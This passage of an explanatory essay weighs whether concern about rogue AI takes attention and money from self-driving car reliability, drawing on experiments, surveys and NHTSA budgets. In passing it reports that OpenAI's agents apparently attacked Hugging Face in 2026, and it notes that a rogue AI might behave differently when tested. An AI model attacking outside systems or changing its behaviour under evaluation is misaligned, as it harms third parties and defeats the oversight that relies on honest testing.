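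The claim is most convincing when it is about scarce people and time, because it can then be true even if everyone still cares about car crashes. A congressional committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. If Cummings is right about the shortage of expertise, an engineer who leaves NHTSA for a new institute that tests language models is hard to replace. Officials who rank dangers by their worst possible outcome will also put human extinction above any number of collisions. Companies may also prefer to discuss future machines because nobody can sue over them yet.

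### The reply

The simplest reply is that the total amount of concern is not fixed. Someone who reads about an AI system escaping its developers' control may become more suspicious of all AI, including the software in a robotaxi. Attention to rogue AI may also displace attention to other subjects, such as tax policy or sport, rather than to reliability.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction claim into two steps. The first is that talk of extinction has effects such as more hype and investment, and the second is that those effects draw attention away from present harms. Either step can fail. The release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment does not in itself stop anybody from dealing with present harms. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when warnings are abstract,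 concern only systems that do not exist yet, and explicitly play down current harms.

OpenAI found that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Such incidents make warnings about rogue AI less speculative, but they may also take more news coverage from reliability than a hypothetical danger did.

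A second reply is that work on reliability, misuse and rogue AI uses many of the same methods. Robotaxi companies write safety cases, and the UK's AI Security Institute has studied how to write them for advanced AI models. A 2025 California law requires developers of such models to report critical safety incidents, much as NHTSA requires car companies to report crashes. The same institution can also work on both reliability and misuse. According to NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, one research programme covers component failures, hazards that arise without a fault, and deliberate attacks on a vehicle's software and sensors.

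Work on reliability overlaps only partly with work on misuse or rogue AI. A specialist in lidar may know little about language models, and a rogue AI system might behave differently because it is being tested, which a pedestrian detector does not do. A shared programme can also make the competition more direct, because money that NHTSA's programme spends on cybersecurity cannot go to detection in fog.

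Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophic risk had often benefited from each other, even though they were unwilling to work together.

Public concern, political attention and money need separate evidence because they don't always move together. People can worry about both kinds of danger while Congress finds time for only one, and Congress can hold hearings on both while cutting the budget of the agency that investigates cars.

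### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

They randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within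 ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing 69 hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

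| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
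| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harms went up, though only one increase was statistically significant, and the seventh went down.

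The drop in Study 2 just missed statistical significance, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an average fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale across the two studies, which chance could explain. But the two results differ by more than chance usually produces, so the design may have mattered. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one statement per category, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Study 3's results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely on any of its three ten-point ratings.

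Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe. In the University of Zurich statement *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention from present problems.

The experiments did not ask about self-driving cars, and the immediate harms they covered, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, differ from a car failing to detect a pedestrian. Participants read five headlines once, which is a poor approximation of months of news coverage, and did so two years before the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature has to choose what to spend money on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction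 effect on individuals but do not settle the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Surveys on self-driving cars and AI

Two long-running American surveys do not show worry about self-driving cars falling as worry about AI in general rose, the pattern we would expect if the general worry displaced the specific one. The motoring organisation AAA asks each winter whether people would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and the Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

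| Year | Afraid to ride in a self-driving car (AAA) | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 55% | 38% |
| 2023 | 68% | 52% |
| 2024 | 66% | 51% |
| 2025 | 61% | 50% |

Both figures jumped in 2023 and then changed slowly. A general distrust of new technology might have moved them together, and the Cruise crash of October 2023 could have kept fear of self-driving cars high even if something else was distracting people. AAA also ran its 2023 survey in January, before that spring's open letters about extinction. The surveys show no sign of displacement but cannot rule it out.

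In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report self-driving cars' collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. Respondents did not have to choose between this and anything else, and the survey took place before the summer's incidents.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three types of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of the experts, and centralisation of power came second with 23.5%. If the experts had chosen at random, each type would have received 12.5%, so even the leading concern was far from dominant. Overreliance and unsafe use, the category that best fits a driver who trusts Level 2 software too much, came eighth. The experts ranked it 20th for severity, which suggests that they gave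 it more attention than their own severity ratings would justify.

Warnings of extinction may also be too ineffective to distract many people from reliability. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to win public support for AI governance, argues that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about harms close to their own lives. A robotaxi passing a school bus is an example of such a harm.

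### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Angwin's own example ended up weakening her argument. In November 2023, within a week of the AI Safety Summit, the British government introduced the bill that became the Automated Vehicles Act. Lawyers had spent years preparing the bill, so the summit did not cause it, but the summit evidently did not stop the government from introducing it.

The US federal government worked on automated vehicle policy for much of 2025 and 2026, largely to make the vehicles easier to deploy. In April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised a framework that would "slash red tape", according to Land Line's *NHTSA plans road ahead for AVs*. NHTSA held a workshop that November and a public meeting in March 2026.

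Congress took up the subject too. *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards* (Madden, 2026) describes a February hearing at which senators pressed the two companies about software failures and crashes. A few days later, a House panel voted 12 to 11 to advance the Self Drive Act, which would set federal rules but limit state and city rules (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Debbie Dingell, one of the bill's sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it.

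NHTSA also proposed changes to standards written for cars with drivers. Some are harmless to reliability. National Law Review's *NHTSA’s Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026) describes one about a tyre label that has to go on the "driver's side", which a car without a driver's seat does not have. Others matter more, such as a proposal on 26 June 2026 to let driverless vehicles do without brake pedals. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, these vehicles would still have to meet the existing stopping distances, but the measurement would start when the software sends the braking command, so a car that detected a pedestrian two seconds late could pass. On the same day, NHTSA withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles and making their safety more transparent.

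In July, the Department of Transportation told developers that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders" endangers the public, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that NHTSA was preparing requirements for "behavioral competencies", the things an automated vehicle must be able to do, with tests to measure them. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In the meantime, NHTSA would continue to use recalls to address individual faults, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*.

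This is close to the driving test that Angwin had asked for in 2023. According to an entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, the tests should be objective, practicable and repeatable, and NHTSA also wants metrics to predict and track safety. Morrison wants a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Fixed tests can provide that certainty for known hazards, such as a stopped school bus, but a car could pass all of them and still miss something nobody thought to test.

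Governments took fewer binding measures against misuse and rogue AI. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models later that year. After the incidents of summer 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in September. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, must report crashes and are subject to federal investigations and recalls. Much of that difference dates from 1966, when Congress gave the federal government power over vehicle defects, but it does show that federal law still covered reliability.

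### Why action on both is weak evidence

The government acted on self-driving cars in July 2026 while rogue AI was in the news, but the timing makes this a poor test of whether concern about rogue AI takes attention from reliability. The department's warning about first responders came before the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. The report of the planned requirements appeared on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack and four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, so officials must have started planning the requirements well before the attack became news.

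Even perfect timing would prove little, because crowding out is a comparison with something nobody can observe:

attention lost = attention there would have been without the other concern − actual attention.

Suppose a committee held two hearings on self-driving cars last year and four this year, but would have held six this year if it had not spent two days on rogue AI. The distraction claim would be true even though the number of hearings doubled. Interest in AI of every kind has grown since ChatGPT, which could also hide the effect by raising attention to both subjects even while each reduces attention to the other.

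Different officials also often handle the two subjects. NHTSA's defect investigators would not have been investigating OpenAI in July, so their activity provides little evidence of whether the subjects compete for attention. Competition is more likely where the same people handle both, as in congressional committees, a president's office or a newspaper's technology desk. No study appears to have measured it there.

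### NHTSA's staff and budget

NHTSA's resources did shrink. The money in the table is for vehicle safety, which includes standards, defect investigations and research on all kinds of vehicle. The agency's budgets do not give a separate total for automated driving. The staff figures cover the whole agency and come from NHTSA, except the 2024 figure, which comes from its budget request of a year earlier, NHTSA (2025).

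| Fiscal year | President's request ($ million) | Approved by Congress ($ million) | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 304 | 223 | 762 |
| 2025 | 248 | 223 | 782 |
| 2026 | 223 | 200 | 590 |
| 2027 | 212 | Undecided | 544 requested |

Congress approved $210 million for 2023 and 6% more for 2024, a budget it settled after a year of intense public discussion of human extinction from AI. Later, between 2025 and 2026, the agency lost about a quarter of its staff and a tenth of its vehicle-safety money. The further reduction requested for 2027 is mostly administrative, because 59 posts would move to shared offices elsewhere in the department.

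The first cuts came in February 2025, when NHTSA lost 4% of its staff in a government-wide cull of probationary workers, according to *NHTSA culls 4% of staff as DOGE cuts hit auto safety agency* (Charniga and Lawrence, 2025). Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency* puts total departures at 70 to 80, including three people from a very small autonomous-vehicle team. One dismissed employee said the cuts would weaken the government's ability to understand Tesla's safety case. EVMagz, citing the Financial Times, reported that the roughly 30 dismissals disproportionately affected automation safety.

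A larger loss followed when employees took financial incentives to leave. By July 2025, NHTSA was losing more than 25% of its employees, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025). Duffy said the department had not cut any safety-critical staff. The department as a whole lost about 7%, but most of its employees work in aviation. Outside the aviation agency, it lost about 18%, so NHTSA's loss was larger than average, but other agencies also lost many employees.

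### Did rogue AI cause the cuts?

Nothing in the public record suggests that it did, and other explanations fit better. If officials had been moving resources from reliability to rogue AI, they would probably have protected the people who worked on rogue AI. But in February 2025, journalists reported that the same job cuts threatened the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models.

The 2026 budget looks like general cost-cutting. Within vehicle safety, Congress cut funding for rulemaking, enforcement, research and public information by 18% each from the year before. If Congress had lost interest in automated driving in particular, the cuts would probably have been less even. The probation rule affected automation staff early because many of them were new, as NHTSA had set up its automation office only in 2023.

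Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team oversaw the dismissals while NHTSA was investigating Tesla, and that Musk had accused the agency of holding back self-driving technology. NHTSA called the cuts "modest". Musk has warned about rogue AI for years, but no report gives that as a reason for the cuts. His business interest is a more plausible motive, though the wider round of cuts would have reached NHTSA anyway.

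NHTSA is directing its remaining staff toward deregulation. In its 2027 budget, the agency assigns its Office of Automation Safety to pursue regulatory actions that remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers". It also wants American developers to compete on equal terms with foreign ones. Its three headline initiatives for the year are fuel-economy rules, the automated-vehicle framework and support for the police. Officials who are rewriting the rule on brake pedals have less time to study missed detections, so there is better evidence that deregulation is taking staff time from reliability than that concern about rogue AI is.

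Industry pressure may have contributed. Brooks (2026), testifying to a House subcommittee for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called some of the bills before it "anti-consumer gifts to industry". Crashes create pressure in the opposite direction. Claims Journal attributes the planned behaviour requirements to recent mishaps, including those involving construction zones and school buses, and does not suggest that concern about rogue AI hastened or delayed them.

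### Research money

NHTSA has about $107 million for vehicle-safety research in 2026, up from $104 million in 2025. About two-thirds of it comes from the 2021 infrastructure law. The largest threat to this research is that the law's extra payments stop after 2026 unless Congress replaces them.

Funding has been erratic for a smaller research body, the Department of Transportation's Highly Automated Systems Safety Center of Excellence. The centre appears to have had about $8 million in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, according to budget tables from govinfo, the government's document archive. White House (2026) tables appear to show $4 million for 2026 and nothing for 2027. The previous year's budget had also shown nothing for 2026, so the centre may still receive money for 2027. None of these documents lists concern about rogue AI as a reason for the changes.

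Public spending to prevent misuse and rogue AI has been small by comparison, at least in the United States. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, less than the $13 million increase in NHTSA's vehicle-safety budget that year. The UK spends far more on its AI Security Institute, about £66 million a year, but that money could not have gone to NHTSA. These figures do not cover government decisions after the summer of 2026.

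In at least one case, concern about catastrophe brought money to reliability research. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million in grants for research on the safety of machine-learning systems. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety mainly because of catastrophic risks, helped to pay for the programme. Some of the problems it covers, such as detecting when a neural network receives unfamiliar input, also arise in perception for automated driving. One programme is too little evidence to tell whether such concern takes attention and money from reliability overall.

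### Company spending

Self-driving cars draw far more private money than AI safety research does. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and Waymo raised $5.6 billion from investors in 2024. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical research on AI safety, less than a hundredth of what Waymo had raised. Redirecting all of it to robotaxis would hardly have changed what their developers could spend. The companies do not publish how much they spend on perception, or how they divide spending between reliability and expansion into new cities and larger fleets, so outsiders cannot tell whether the share for reliability has changed.

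Companies also have strong reasons to spend on reliability that do not depend on public debate. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and in 2026 the company settled another lawsuit over a deadly crash involving Full Self-Driving. A serious failure can also end a business, as the San Francisco crash did for Cruise. Competition can encourage companies to improve reliability, but a company that fears losing a city to a rival may also launch before its software is ready.

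Language models may still draw money and engineers away from self-driving cars. Alphabet decides how much to invest in Waymo and how much in data centres and language models, and an engineer who can train a perception network can often earn more by training a language model. If this is happening, the cause is the commercial appeal of language models, not concern that they might go rogue. A company's loss of perception engineers to language-model work would therefore not be evidence that concern about misuse or rogue AI takes resources from reliability.
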